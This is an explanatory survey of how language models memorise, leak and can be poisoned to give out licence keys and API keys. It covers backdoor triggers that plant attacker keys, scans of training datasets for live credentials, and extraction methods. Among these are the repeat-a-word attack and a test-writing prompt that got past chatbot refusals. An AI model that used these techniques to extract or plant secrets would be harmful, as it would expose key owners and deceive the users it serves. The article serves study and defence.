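# Poisoning AI models to give out licence keys and other secrets from their training data

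## What does it mean to poison a model so that it gives out keys?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, on enormous collections of text, much of it copied from the public web. Some of that text contains software licence keys, passwords, and API keys, which identify an account to an online service. These strings are secrets in a practical sense because anyone who has one gets the access or rights that come with it.

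A model can store a secret from its training text and later print it for a stranger, even if no attacker interfered with the training. In poisoning, someone deliberately tampers with the training text, or with the model before its eventual owner trains it further, so that the model gives out secrets more easily or prints a key the attacker has chosen.

### How a model learns to predict

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a random key usually splits into several tokens. Lecture slides from Vassar (2025) describe training as a loop in which the model predicts the next word at each position in a body of text and is then adjusted to reduce its error. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is the word that comes next. The method of adjustment, gradient descent, changes the model's internal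 numbers (its weights) a little at a time to make the correct word more probable.

The usual measure of that error is called loss. For a single token, loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability close to 1 gives a loss close to 0, and a tiny probability gives a large loss. For a string of k tokens, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022), in *Truth Serum*, a study of how poisoning weakens privacy, take the average:

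loss = −(1/k) × [log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + … + log p(tₖ | t₁ … tₖ₋₁)]

Here p(t₂ | t₁) is the probability of the second token given the first, and so on down the string.

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* that standard training applies the same objective to each token of an API key as to the code around it. With ordinary prose, a model can lower its loss by learning grammar and facts that also help it predict other sentences. A random key has no such pattern, so the model can only get a very low loss on it by memorising the characters.

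Training usually has at least two stages. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns about language and the world by predicting tokens in vast amounts of text (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). The second is fine-tuning, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines as adapting a pretrained model to a specific task or field by training it further on data for that purpose. A company might fine-tune a model on its own code or its customer emails. Such datasets are often private, so leaks from them can expose secrets. They are also small, and *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on smaller, task-specific datasets increases memorisation and leakage.

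### One key, four terms

Suppose a fictional firm called Larkspur sells a drawing program, and each customer gets a licence key that unlocks one copy. An employee writes an installation script for a customer, leaves the customer's key, LARK-7Q4MX2ZD, in it, and uploads the script to a public code-sharing site. Months later, an AI developer's crawler copies the script into a pretraining collection.

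The eight characters after the hyphen are random, drawn from 26 letters and 10 digits, which allows about 2.8 trillion combinations. For simplicity, we treat each character as one token. A model that has never seen the key can do no better than give each character a probability of 1/36, a loss of about 5.2 bits per character (using logarithms to base 2). If training raises the probability of each correct character to 0.9, the loss drops to about 0.15 bits per character, and the model will produce the whole key about 43% of the time when given the right opening text.

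Memorisation means that the model has stored a specific training string. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) loosely defines it as the model giving a training sequence an unusually high probability. The baseline comes from comparable sequences that were not in the training data, because a capable model can complete a good deal of text that it never saw. In the paper's tests on Wikipedia passages, the model OLMo 2 32B reproduced 10-token endings from its training data 7.54% of the time, and endings from outside it 1.84% of the time. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore ordinary predictability.

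Random keys are easier to judge than prose, since knowledge of English doesn't help anyone guess LARK-7Q4MX2ZD. Secrets that people choose are harder to judge. Tramèr and colleagues observe that any model trained on a large dataset will tend to rate 123456 as more likely than 418463, whether or not either number was somebody's PIN.

Extraction means getting the memorised string out of the trained model by querying it. A stranger types the lines of Larkspur's script that come just before the key (the prefix), and the model continues with the key. At 43% per attempt, five attempts would produce the key at least once about 94% of the time. But a memorised string can still be too unlikely to extract. Cooper and colleagues found book passages that Llama 3.1 70B would generate with a probability of around 10⁻²⁷, which is high enough to show memorisation but far too low for anyone to obtain them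 by sampling. They would call a sequence extractable only if it is nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of queries.

If a user pastes in a document containing a licence key and the chatbot repeats it, the key comes from the conversation, not the training data. This may still be a leak, but it does not count here because the model need not have memorised the key.

Data poisoning involves a second outsider, who gets at the training data before training starts. NIST defines it as an attack in which the adversary controls part of that data. This is plausible for web-scale datasets because some are lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Larkspur's attacker might know how the firm's scripts begin without knowing the key. She could publish text built around that opening to make the trained model reveal more about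 what follows it. She could also poison the data for a quite different purpose, by publishing scripts that contain a key of her own.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger appears in its input. If the attacker's pages pair a phrase with her own key, the model may print her key whenever a user types the phrase and behave normally otherwise. Standard testing can therefore miss a backdoor, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) notes.

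Poisoning and backdoors overlap but are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. An attacker can poison data to make a secret leak without installing a trigger, as Tramèr and colleagues did. It is also possible to build a backdoor without touching anyone's training data, by altering the model's weights directly, which NIST calls model poisoning.

### Leaked, planted or invented

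A chatbot may print something that looks like a licence key for at least three reasons, and the output looks much the same in each case.

The key may be leaked, meaning that it belonged to someone else and the model repeated it from its training data. In the example, the leak harms Larkspur and its customer. The amount of harm depends on whether the key is still live, meaning that its issuer still accepts it. Larkspur may have cancelled the key long before the model was finished, in which case the model has still leaked training data but the key no longer works.

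The attacker may plant the key in the training data. She learns nothing new when the model gives it out, because she wrote it herself, and the likely victim is the person using the model. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding assistant that writes encryption code with a fixed key already in it. A programmer who uses the code encrypts messages with a key that the attacker holds. In the paper's experiments, a small model fine-tuned on poisoned data could reproduce random keys of up to 100 characters when the trigger appeared. An attacker could plant a licence key in the same way, but it is less obvious what she would gain.

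Or the model may have made the key up. Key formats are regular enough to imitate. Zhao and colleagues describe API keys that have fixed opening characters, a limited set of allowed characters and a set length, about 35 characters for the AI company DeepSeek and about 108 for Anthropic's Claude. A model that has seen enough examples can produce a valid-looking key, meaning a string in the right format, even if no such key exists.

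A researcher who holds the training data can easily tell a leaked key from an invented one, but this is hard for anyone else. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on keys they had collected, prompted it, and classed every output that matched none of those keys as a hallucination. Some of the false keys could be recognised because they repeated sequences of characters. In samples of 100 authentic keys from each of five providers, no four-character sequence appeared more than once in a key from four of the providers, or more than twice in a key from the fifth. A filter based on this can remove keys with too much repetition, but it cannot show that the remaining keys are real. To be certain, an attacker has to try a key on the service or arrange some other check beforehand.

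Conversely, a key can work without having leaked from anyone. Whether it leaked depends partly on what kind of key it is.

### What makes a key work

An API key is usually a random string that means nothing by itself. The service keeps a record of the keys it has issued and checks each key it receives against that record. An invented key therefore fails unless it matches one in the record. If a real key leaks, the owner can cancel it, and the copy stored in the model no longer works.

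Some programs check licence keys without contacting a server. The program runs the key's characters through a built-in formula and tests whether the result belongs to a set of valid solutions. Someone who takes the program apart and recovers the formula can write a key generator, or keygen, that produces keys the program accepts even though the vendor never issued them. An invented key might plausibly work only against this kind of check, and how plausibly depends on the arithmetic of the formula. The vendor also can't easily cancel such a key, because copies already installed don't check with a server whether it is still valid.

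Online activation adds a check with the vendor. The program may test the key's format first, then send the key, sometimes with hardware details, to a server that compares it with a database. A key can pass one check and fail the other. Office Genuine Advantage, a validation scheme for Microsoft Office that became mandatory for Office Update users in October 2006, rejected widely leaked keys and also keygen-made keys that could pass activation. A report that a key works for these products is therefore incomplete, because the key may have passed only the first check.

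Some licence keys are public. Microsoft publishes lists of generic volume licence keys for Windows on its support pages. An organisation installs one on each computer, which then activates against a Key Management Services host, a server on the organisation's local network. The host needs its own key, which is not on the public list. According to Microsoft, the generic keys will not activate a retail copy of Windows. A chatbot that recites one has probably memorised it, since such a list can spread widely, but it has not revealed a secret by the definition above, because holding the key confers no licence.

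### Who the attacker is

What an attacker can achieve depends on how much access she has to the model and its training. An ordinary user, who can only type prompts, has the least. Zhao and colleagues attack from this position. They prompt the model with variations of the standard code for calling a service, which is usually public, hoping to come close to the text that preceded a real key in the training data.

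An attacker who can add training text has more options. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that an outsider can get text into pretraining data by putting pages on the web, while later training stages require access that an ordinary web user does not have. An attacker could have that access without breaking in, for example as one of the outside contractors who often supply fine-tuning data.

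The supplier of the base model, which others download and fine-tune, is in an even better position. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, study a supplier who trains a backdoor into the model before releasing it, waits for a victim to fine-tune it, and then recovers the victim's data with ordinary queries. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, edit the weights by hand to capture individual training examples, but the most powerful version of their attack requires the attacker to see the fine-tuned weights.

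Many models also come with program code that the victim has to run. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, hide an attack in that code. During fine-tuning, the attack searches the data for secrets and forces the model to memorise them. It also attaches a check code to each secret so the attacker can later tell a true leak from a hallucination.

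| Attacker's position | What she controls | What she must already know |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Queries to the finished model | The key's format and text likely to come before it |
| Some training text | A small part of the data before training, then queries | To expose a stranger's secret: its possible values and about eight tokens of the text before it. To plant a key: the key itself and a suitable trigger |
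| The base model | The weights until release, then queries or, for the strongest attack, a view of the fine-tuned weights | Which model the victim built from hers, and roughly what the victim's data looks like |
| The model's code | Code that runs during the victim's fine-tuning, then queries | The format of the secrets |

The attacker does not need to know the stranger's secret in advance in any of these positions. The attacks differ, though, in what their queries must return. Those by Zhao and colleagues and by Li and colleagues need only the model's text. Tramèr and colleagues rank every possible value of a secret by the model's loss, which requires access to probabilities that many commercial services do not show to users.

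## How do keys get into training data, and which does a model memorise?

Most keys get into training data by accident, as Larkspur's did. Models don't seem to memorise most of the random keys that they are trained on.

### From a public file to a training set

Developers often leave keys in code they publish by mistake. The security company GitGuardian counted 23,770,171 secrets in code published during 2024 on GitHub, the best-known code-sharing site. That was 25% more than in 2023. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) quotes this count and classes it as a vendor's own measurement. About 4.6% of the 69.6 million public projects GitGuardian scanned contained at least one secret.

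Ordinary web pages contain keys too. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched the landing pages of about 10 million websites and found 1,748 live credentials for 14 services. Most (84%) were in JavaScript, the code that a page sends to the visitor's browser. The keys had been public for an average of 12 months, long enough for more than one crawler to copy them. But a crawler that saves only the first response from a site misses whatever the page loads afterwards, so many of these keys may never get into a text collection.

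The third route is through chatbots. Someone pastes in code containing a key to ask why it doesn't work, and the conversation later ends up in a public dataset of real chats. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* traces two live keys that leaked this way. One gave access to a cloud account tied to a Brazilian lending company. It was in a conversation in the dataset LMSYS-Chat-1M, which other people then copied about 18 times. The other, for the blockchain service Infura, went from a ChatGPT conversation into the dataset WildChat, then spread to 1,131 public datasets and 10,162 places in their files.

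Copying on this scale happens because the makers of training sets build on each other's work. *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Rabin, McGregor and Judd, 2025) describes how version 1.2 of The Stack, a large collection of public source code, supplied the code for another dataset, StarCoder. StarCoder then supplied the code for version 1.7 of Dolma, the open corpus used to train the language model OLMo-7B-v1.7. Larkspur's script could have reached Dolma with its key intact if it carried a permissive software licence and the filter that StarCoder's makers used for personal data and secrets missed the key. Deleting the script from the original site would not have removed it from any of the later collections.

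### What the scans found

Ayrey's firm, Truffle Security, sells secret scanning, so it has a commercial interest in reporting large numbers. It also makes TruffleHog, the scanner that Demir and colleagues used. TruffleHog looks for strings formatted like known types of credential. If verification is on, it then tries each one on the service that issued it to see whether it is live.

Truffle Security ran this test on the public datasets of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and training data, as the newsletter TLDR IT (2026) reported. The firm copied about 815,000 datasets, scanned about 670,000 of them without errors, and examined 187 million files totalling 7.6 petabytes. It found 221,303 different live credentials in 6,003 datasets. Those were fewer than 1% of the datasets, but they included some of the best-known. The Stack and its copies held 51,571 of the live credentials,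 and the Dolma family held 28,110.

Of the 221,303 credentials, 44% were in more than one dataset, and 19,380 were in ten or more. Of the most widely copied ones, 99.3% had passed through a large scraped collection such as The Stack or Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The credentials included 8,594 database logins and 11,496 keys to AI services.

Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, reports that an earlier scan by the same firm found 11,908 live secrets in Common Crawl's December 2024 archive. They appeared on 2.76 million pages, about one in a thousand. One key for Walk Score, which rates how walkable a neighbourhood is, appeared 57,029 times.

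| | Leon | Ayrey | Demir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Common Crawl, December 2024 | Public Hugging Face datasets | Landing pages of about 10 million websites, September 2025 |
| Size | 400 terabytes, compressed | 7.6 petabytes | 11.9 million host names |
| Live credentials | 11,908 | 221,303 | 1,748, for 14 services only |
| Repetition | 63% on more than one page | 44% in more than one dataset | Spread over 9,804 websites |

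Truffle Security found about 30 live credentials per terabyte in both of its scans. The similar rates may be a coincidence, because one archive is compressed and the other contains many duplicates.

Leon's evidence does not fully support the title of his post. He scanned Common Crawl, which DeepSeek and many other developers use, but could not check which pages DeepSeek kept. Ayrey says the makers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama keep their training data private, so his scan cannot show what is in it.

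Demir and colleagues also object that the Common Crawl scan misses keys that a page loads after the first response, which makes the count too low. They add that the scan doesn't separate sensitive keys from those that are safe to publish, which makes the count too high.

Scans that count only live keys also undercount the keys that a model might repeat, because a model can memorise a cancelled key as easily as a live one, even though the cancelled key does no further harm. Demir and colleagues found 1,037 strings that looked like OpenAI keys, of which 181 still worked. They attribute most of the failures among keys with such distinctive formats to owners who had already cancelled or replaced them.

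None of the three studies gives a figure for licence keys, and their method is poorly suited to finding one. TruffleHog confirms a key by contacting its issuer, which doesn't work for licence keys that a program checks on the user's own computer. Counting every string in the right format can greatly overstate the number of real keys. TruffleHog's pattern for GitHub credentials accepts any string of 40 hexadecimal characters. It matched about 1.9 million strings on the pages that Demir and colleagues searched, but only 119 of them worked.

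### A key in the data may not be in the model

Ayrey writes that keys in published datasets also end up in model weights. His scan doesn't test this, and Rabin and colleagues give a reason for caution. They compared two releases of OLMo-7B and the versions of Dolma used to train them. The newer data contained 65% fewer code snippets with secret keys and 91% fewer with email addresses, but 16% more with phone numbers. They then gave each model snippets from its own training data with the sensitive part masked, and asked it to fill that part in.

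When attacked with ten attempts per prompt, the newer model, which was trained on a cleaner dataset, gave out the right string in 2.41% of cases, a rate 29% higher than the older model's. But on ordinary programming tasks, it printed sensitive training data in only 0.1% of cases, compared with 0.54% for the older model.

The comparison is limited because the rates combine keys, phone numbers and email addresses, the two models answered different prompts, and only a few dozen of several thousand queries succeeded. But with the most effective style of prompt, the newer model also had a higher rate for secret keys alone, despite having far fewer keys in its training data. The number of keys in a dataset is therefore a poor predictor of how many a model will repeat.

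### Measuring memorisation with canaries

To find out what makes a model memorise a key, researchers need to know exactly which keys were in the training data and how often each appeared. They therefore add made-up secrets, called canaries, and test whether the model memorises them. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) developed this method in *The Secret Sharer*, and researchers still use their measure of memorisation, called exposure.

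The researcher lists every value that the canary could have had and sorts the list by the model's loss. Rank 1 goes to the value that surprises the model least. Then:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

A six-digit code has 1,000,000 possible values, and log₂(1,000,000) is about 19.9, so its exposure is at most 19.9 bits. Exposure reaches that maximum when the model ranks the true code first. If the model ranks the code 9,018th, exposure falls by log₂(9,018), or about 13.1, to 6.8 bits. At rank 230, it falls by log₂(230), or about 7.8, to 12.1 bits.

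Each additional bit halves the number of guesses that an attacker needs. Someone guessing without the model would need about 500,000 attempts on average, while an attacker who works down the model's ranking needs 9,018 in the first case and 230 in the second. If the model has not memorised the code, the code lands at a random place in the ranking and its exposure is as likely to be below 1 bit as above it, so a score near 1 is no sign of memorisation.

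The maximum exposure depends on the type of secret. Larkspur's eight random characters allow 2.8 trillion values, so exposure could reach 41.4 bits. Scoring every candidate would take far too long, so researchers estimate exposure instead. They can score a random sample of candidates and see what fraction the model rates at least as likely as the true secret. Carlini and colleagues also fitted a curve to the losses to estimate ranks that a sample cannot measure.

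Comparing a secret with only a sample of the possible alternatives limits the score it can get. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tested codes shaped much like licence keys, with a three-letter prefix and two groups of four letters or digits. There were about 8.8 trillion possible codes, but they compared each true code with only 19,999 others, so the highest possible score was 14.3 bits. A code that ranks first in such a sample could still rank below hundreds of millions of others in the full set.

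A high rank also does not mean that the model will print the secret. In one test by Carlini and colleagues, the model ranked a nine-digit canary first out of a billion candidates. But when they gave it the words before the number, the digit it ranked most likely to come first was wrong. A user who took the model's most likely choice at each step would not have got the canary, although an attacker with access to the probabilities could have found it with a better search.

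### How much repetition matters

The model in that test was tiny by current standards, with about 600,000 weights, and its training text was 5 megabytes of financial news. It memorised the number completely from a single copy. The model was too small to store the whole text. When Carlini and colleagues reduced the weights to 8 bits each, leaving room for about 0.6 megabytes, the canary still ranked first.

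They also ruled out the explanation that the model had trained for too long. In a test on a smaller sample of the news text, exposure rose while the model was still getting better at predicting unseen text. It peaked at the tenth pass through the data, when that improvement stopped. Models also memorised real secrets. They trained models on the emails of individual employees of the energy company Enron and recovered three of the ten credit card and social security numbers they tested.

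A single copy was enough because the small model went through its text many times. Carlini and colleagues found a very different result for Smart Compose, the Google tool that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email, which was trained on a billion sequences of words. Canaries that appeared once left no measurable trace, and even 10,000 copies raised exposure only to about 10 bits, too low to recover the canary. The effect of the number of copies therefore depends on how much other text there is and how many times the model goes through it.

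Later work on much larger models confirmed that duplication increases memorisation. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that memorisation grows with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The pattern was less regular in the paper's repeat tests on models with other training data. Zhao and colleagues cite a similar 2022 finding that models regenerate duplicated sequences at disproportionately high rates.

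Fine-tuning needs far fewer copies than Smart Compose did. *PrivCode* (2025) tested canaries of five types, including passwords, on the code model CodeQwen1.5-7B. All five types appeared in the model's output, whether the fine-tuning data held 10 or 100 copies of each canary.

These results suggest that a model is much more likely to memorise a key that many people have posted, such as one of Microsoft's generic Windows keys, than the one Larkspur issued to a single customer. Code models also memorise the licence texts that developers attach to their code. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that they reproduce these standard legal texts, probably because the texts, unlike a customer's key, recur so often.

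Whether a model memorises a key depends on how many copies are left in its training set after the developer has combined its sources and removed duplicates. The Infura key was in 1,131 datasets, but a developer doesn't train on all of them, so the key may not be in many models. The Walk Score key is perhaps a stronger candidate, since its 57,029 copies were in a single crawl. Neither Ayrey nor Leon checked whether any model repeats these keys.

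The number of copies can also be a poor guide to what a model memorises. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to sort customers' questions to a bank, and added 64 canaries, each linking a made-up customer to a four-digit code. When every canary appeared four times, the median exposure was 3.4 bits. When the training run also included other canaries that appeared more often, the median for those with four copies rose to 13.3 bits, the highest possible. The model may have learned from the frequent canaries to link names with codes in general, which made each new link easier to learn. If so, a key would be at greater risk in a dataset with many other keys.

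Memorisation also depended on when the copies appeared in training. With eight copies of each canary and a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), median exposure was 3.7 bits for copies early in training and 13.3 bits for copies near the end, possibly because the model had less time to forget the late ones. But many developers reduce the learning rate as training goes on. When Schwarzschild and colleagues did this, the order reversed, with early copies scoring 8.8 bits and late ones 1.3, presumably because the late adjustments were too small for the model to memorise much.

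### What surrounds the key

In the same study, the text around the code had a greater effect than the number of copies. The model always had to write the code in its answer, but the customer's message already included the code in one version of the training data and had it blanked out in another. The researchers hid the code in both cases when they tested the models.

Median exposure reached the maximum of 13.3 bits by 16 copies when the code was blanked out in training, but stayed below 1.2 bits even after 64 copies when the code was visible. The model that saw the code had learned to copy it from the message, and when the researchers put a different code there, the model copied that one every time.

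They also showed the longer codes to a model that reads screenshots, and again the model memorised less when the code was easier to work out from the input. After a visible code had appeared 128 times, median exposure was 1.4 bits. When they blacked the code out, four appearances were enough to reach the maximum. Codes that were present in disguise, for example in binary, mostly fell in between.

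Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on support emails in which the customer quotes a licence key and the agent repeats it in the reply. If training adjusts the model only for errors in the reply, as in these experiments, the model can lower its loss by copying the key, so training does little to make it memorise the key. If the agent instead looks up the key and sends it to a customer who never mentioned it, the model can only get it right by memorising it. Pretraining gives less protection because the model has to predict every token in a document, including the key's first appearance.

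A model can also get a secret right by learning the rule that generates it. *TRAP* (2026) separates this from memorisation by using invented job applicants whose secret codes follow from other details in their records. At the easiest of five levels, the rule is a small lookup table. At the hardest, it is a weighted sum of six values that wraps round at a fixed limit, so similar applicants get very different codes. For applicants outside the training data, models often got the easiest codes right but never the hardest, so any correct answers at the hardest level for applicants in the training data must have been memorised. If a vendor calculates licence keys from customers' details, a model that gives a correct key could likewise have either memorised it or learned the rule.

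Even when a model has memorised a random key, it needs a cue in the text to produce it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that distinctive surroundings help, such as the name of the provider, the web address of the service or the name of the setting that holds the key. This fits how a model predicts each token from the text before it. If a thousand scripts contain the same line, each followed by a different key, the line doesn't indicate which key comes next. Larkspur's script contains the firm's name, which appears in few other documents. Zhao and colleagues do not test their explanation separately.

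### Why some keys are easier than others

In *Understanding Privacy Risks in Code Models Through Training Dynamics*, Yang, Velasco and colleagues (2025) tracked how six code models learned real secrets during fine-tuning. They took 9,000 Java files from The Stack v2, containing equal numbers of keys, passwords, usernames, email addresses, names and IP addresses, and fine-tuned the models on most of the files for ten passes. For each secret, they recorded the average probability that the model gave to the correct tokens over the ten passes.

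Keys fell into two groups, hard and easy. At least 66% of the 1,200 keys in the training set never exceeded an average probability of 0.1, while about 13% of the keys and IP addresses were between 0.8 and 1.0. Easy keys accounted for most of the leaks. After adjusting for the length and complexity of the surrounding code, Yang and colleagues estimate that hard keys leaked between 10 and 45 percentage points less often than easy ones. The results table lists identical figures for two pairs of different models, which looks like a mistake, so the individual estimates need some caution.

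It is less clear why some random strings are so much easier to memorise. Code models commonly train on The Stack, so some of the six may have already trained on these files, and fine-tuning would then have reinforced what they had memorised. Some of the strings may also not have been keys. Yang and colleagues estimated, from checks by two software researchers, that between 84% and 95% of the items in their dataset were genuinely sensitive. A placeholder that many programmers use would be easy for a model to memorise, and leaking it would do no harm.

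The leak counts also show how far model size matters. *Quantifying Memorization* found that larger models memorise more, and that result held when the paper tested other families of models. Yang and colleagues removed each key and 50 tokens around it, gave the model the rest of the file, and counted how many of the 1,200 keys came back:

| Model | Size (billion weights) | Keys leaked |
|---|---|---|
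| StarCoder2 | 3 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 14 | 40 |
| CodeLlama | 7 | 8 |
| CodeLlama | 13 | 5 |

Within the Qwen family, leaks rise steadily with model size. The CodeLlama models show no such trend, and the most leaks came from one of the two smallest models, which the paper calls StarCoder2 in this table and Stable Code elsewhere. Those two models, with 3 billion parameters each, were trained at twice the learning rate of the others. This may have helped them memorise, but it can't explain why one leaked more than the other. Size matters when the rest of the training is similar, but it is a poor guide to leaks across families. All the files were in Java, and the training set was tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, so these leak rates may not apply to commercial models.

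The way a model splits a key into tokens could also affect whether it memorises the key. Larkspur's eight characters hold 41.4 bits whether they make eight tokens or three, but with three tokens the model has fewer predictions to get right, and each is harder.

There is little direct evidence on how the way a key is split into tokens affects whether a model memorises it. Carlini and colleagues found that a model working letter by letter reached an exposure of 60 bits on a string of random words after 16 copies, while models working word by word scored much higher after only five. However, the two kinds of model were also trained on different text. *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (2024) compares the tokens of real and invented keys, which helps to tell the two apart but doesn't show whether a different split would have made a key harder to memorise.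 Schwarzschild and colleagues put commas between the digits of their four-digit codes so that each digit was a separate token. That made the codes easy to compare, but few real keys split into one token per character.

The effect of length is easier to calculate. If the model has a 0.9 probability of getting each character right, which gave Larkspur's key a 43% chance, it would output a 35-character DeepSeek key in full about 2.5% of the time, and a 108-character Claude key about once in 87,000 attempts. So a long key is only at risk if the model has memorised it almost perfectly.

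Zhao and colleagues found that models memorised some types of key much more than others after identical fine-tuning. They trained each model on 100 keys per provider, each in its own snippet of code, then prompted it for the most likely continuation. LLaMA-3-8B reproduced an average of 59 Google keys and 14 OpenAI keys. Length and format may explain part of this gap, but the model also matters. LLaMA-3-8B reproduced 56 keys for the payment company Stripe, while DeepSeek-Coder-7B reproduced three after the same training.

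## How are memorised keys extracted from a model?

An attacker extracts a memorised key by prompting the model with text similar to what came before the key in the training data, then letting the model continue. She tries many versions of the prompt and keeps every continuation that looks like a key. Telling which are real is usually the hardest part, because a model that hasn't memorised a key will often generate a fake one.

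### Getting a model to write a key

Researchers who have the training data typically test for extraction by splitting a training text in two and giving the model the first part, according to *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026). They count the text as extracted if the model produces the second part exactly.

An outsider doesn't have the training text and must guess how it reads. *CodexLeaks* (Niu, Mirza and colleagues, 2023) showed how much this guess matters in attacks on Codex, the OpenAI model then behind GitHub's coding assistant Copilot. Generic prompts, such as a bare line of code that sets a password, produced a leak less than 1% of the time. A more specific prompt, for example one that also gave the password's first character, raised the probability of an output that looked like a leak from 0.001 to 0.26.

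Public code is a good source of specific prompts because code models train on it. *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* presents DESEC, an extraction method that takes its prompts from public code. Nie and colleagues collected real code files containing keys and cut each file off just after the fixed characters that start every key of that type. The prompt included the unfinished line and up to seven lines before it, so the model only had to supply the random part of the key.

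Chatbots are harder to attack this way because developers train them to hold a conversation and to refuse requests for private data. In *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026) got round many of the refusals by asking the model to write a function that handles secret keys, then to write tests for it. Tests need sample inputs, so the model fills in keys without being asked for real ones. When they left out the test-writing step, refusals rose from 35% to 70% and the attack found only 23% of the leaks that the full version found.

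*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that made ChatGPT abandon its conversational style. The researchers asked it to repeat a single word endlessly. After many repetitions, it began to print unrelated text, including training data at 150 times the normal rate. They spent $200 and collected over 10,000 examples, according to 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. ChatGPT refused when 404 Media tried the attack, and such requests later became a breach of the service's terms, as the outlet's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words Forever Is Now a Terms of Service* reported. The attack gives little control over what comes out, so it is better for showing how much a model has memorised than for finding a particular firm's key.

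If one prompt fails to extract a key, another may still succeed. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, 2024) reports that attackers extract different strings when they change the prompt even slightly, or when they use smaller models or earlier saved versions of the same model. Combining the results yielded up to twice as much extracted text.

### Telling a memorised key from an invented one

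The easiest check is of the key's format. In *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023), Huang and colleagues kept a candidate only if it matched the pattern for its type of key, had a sufficiently varied mix of characters, and contained no obvious sequences or common words. Researchers call candidates that pass such filters plausible, and many later studies count them in the same way.

Zhao and colleagues added a stricter test of variety to their check for repeated sequences. They slide a window of eight characters along the key and calculate the entropy in each position:

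H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of the window made up of character c. Eight different characters give an entropy of 3 bits, and two alternating characters give 1 bit. A candidate fails if the entropy of any window falls below a limit, which Zhao and colleagues set between 1.2 and 1.9 bits depending on the provider.

In one test, these two checks removed only about 9% of the plausible candidates. They kept all 170 real keys, but the share of candidates that were real rose only from 6.2% to 6.9%. Most invented keys look just as random as real ones, so filters of this kind can't remove many more of them.

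The model's token probabilities are a better way to tell real keys from false ones. Nie and colleagues had StarCoder2-15B, an open code model, complete 2,400 prompts, and compared 311 real keys from its output with 311 false ones. In real keys, the first few tokens often had low probabilities, but the probabilities of later tokens rose quickly. By the tenth token, the probabilities for the 100 real Google keys were above 0.9, while many of those for false keys were spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. A likely reason for this pattern is that several memorised keys share the same fixed opening. Once the first random characters match only one of them, the model can assign high probabilities to the rest of that key.

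Real keys also tended to come out in tokens of several characters, while false ones often came out one character at a time. An attacker who sees only the finished text can't use any of these signs.

DESEC uses them while the model is still writing. At each step it scores a possible next token on four things:

- its position in the key
- the average probability of the tokens so far
- its lead over the next most likely token
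- whether it makes the key more or less varied

A simple classifier turns these numbers into an estimate of how likely the token is to belong to a real key. DESEC then ranks the candidate tokens by p(model)^0.75 × p(real), where p(model) is the model's probability for the token and p(real) is the classifier's estimate. It follows several partial keys at once, so a real key with an unlikely start is less likely to be dropped. It also blocks any character that the key format doesn't allow.

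The full method recovered 1,076 real keys from five open code models. It recovered 907 without the classifier and only 514 without the rule blocking invalid characters. That simple rule therefore helped more than the classifier, partly because models often stopped or switched to other code before finishing a key.

A model can assign a high probability to a memorised string that isn't a secret. DeepSeek-Coder had memorised an example key from a cloud provider's documentation, and the classifier labelled the key's tokens as real. Largely for this reason, only 47% of the tokens it labelled as real in that model's output were actually real.

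The third check is to search for the candidate in public code. A long random string will practically never match a published one by chance, so a match is strong evidence that the model didn't invent it. But a string that appears in thousands of files is probably a placeholder, so Ge and colleagues kept only candidates with 1 to 100 matches on GitHub. Two of the researchers then read the surrounding code to rule out test data and made-up examples.

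A failed search proves much less, because the owner may have deleted the key after the model was trained. Neither Niu and colleagues nor Ge and colleagues could tell such deleted keys from invented ones. The search may also cover too little text. Nasr and colleagues first compared ChatGPT's output with 9 terabytes of text they had gathered. For a sample of 494 outputs, that comparison found 70 exact matches, while a manual Google search found 150, according to Dark Reading's *Simple Hacking Technique Can Extract ChatGPT Training Data*.

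Finally, the attacker can try the key on the service that issued it, which is the only way to tell whether the key is live. Nie and colleagues sent requests with the keys where they could and searched GitHub for the rest. Niu and colleagues chose not to log in to anyone's account. A study that stops at a GitHub search leaves out a check that a real attacker would probably make.

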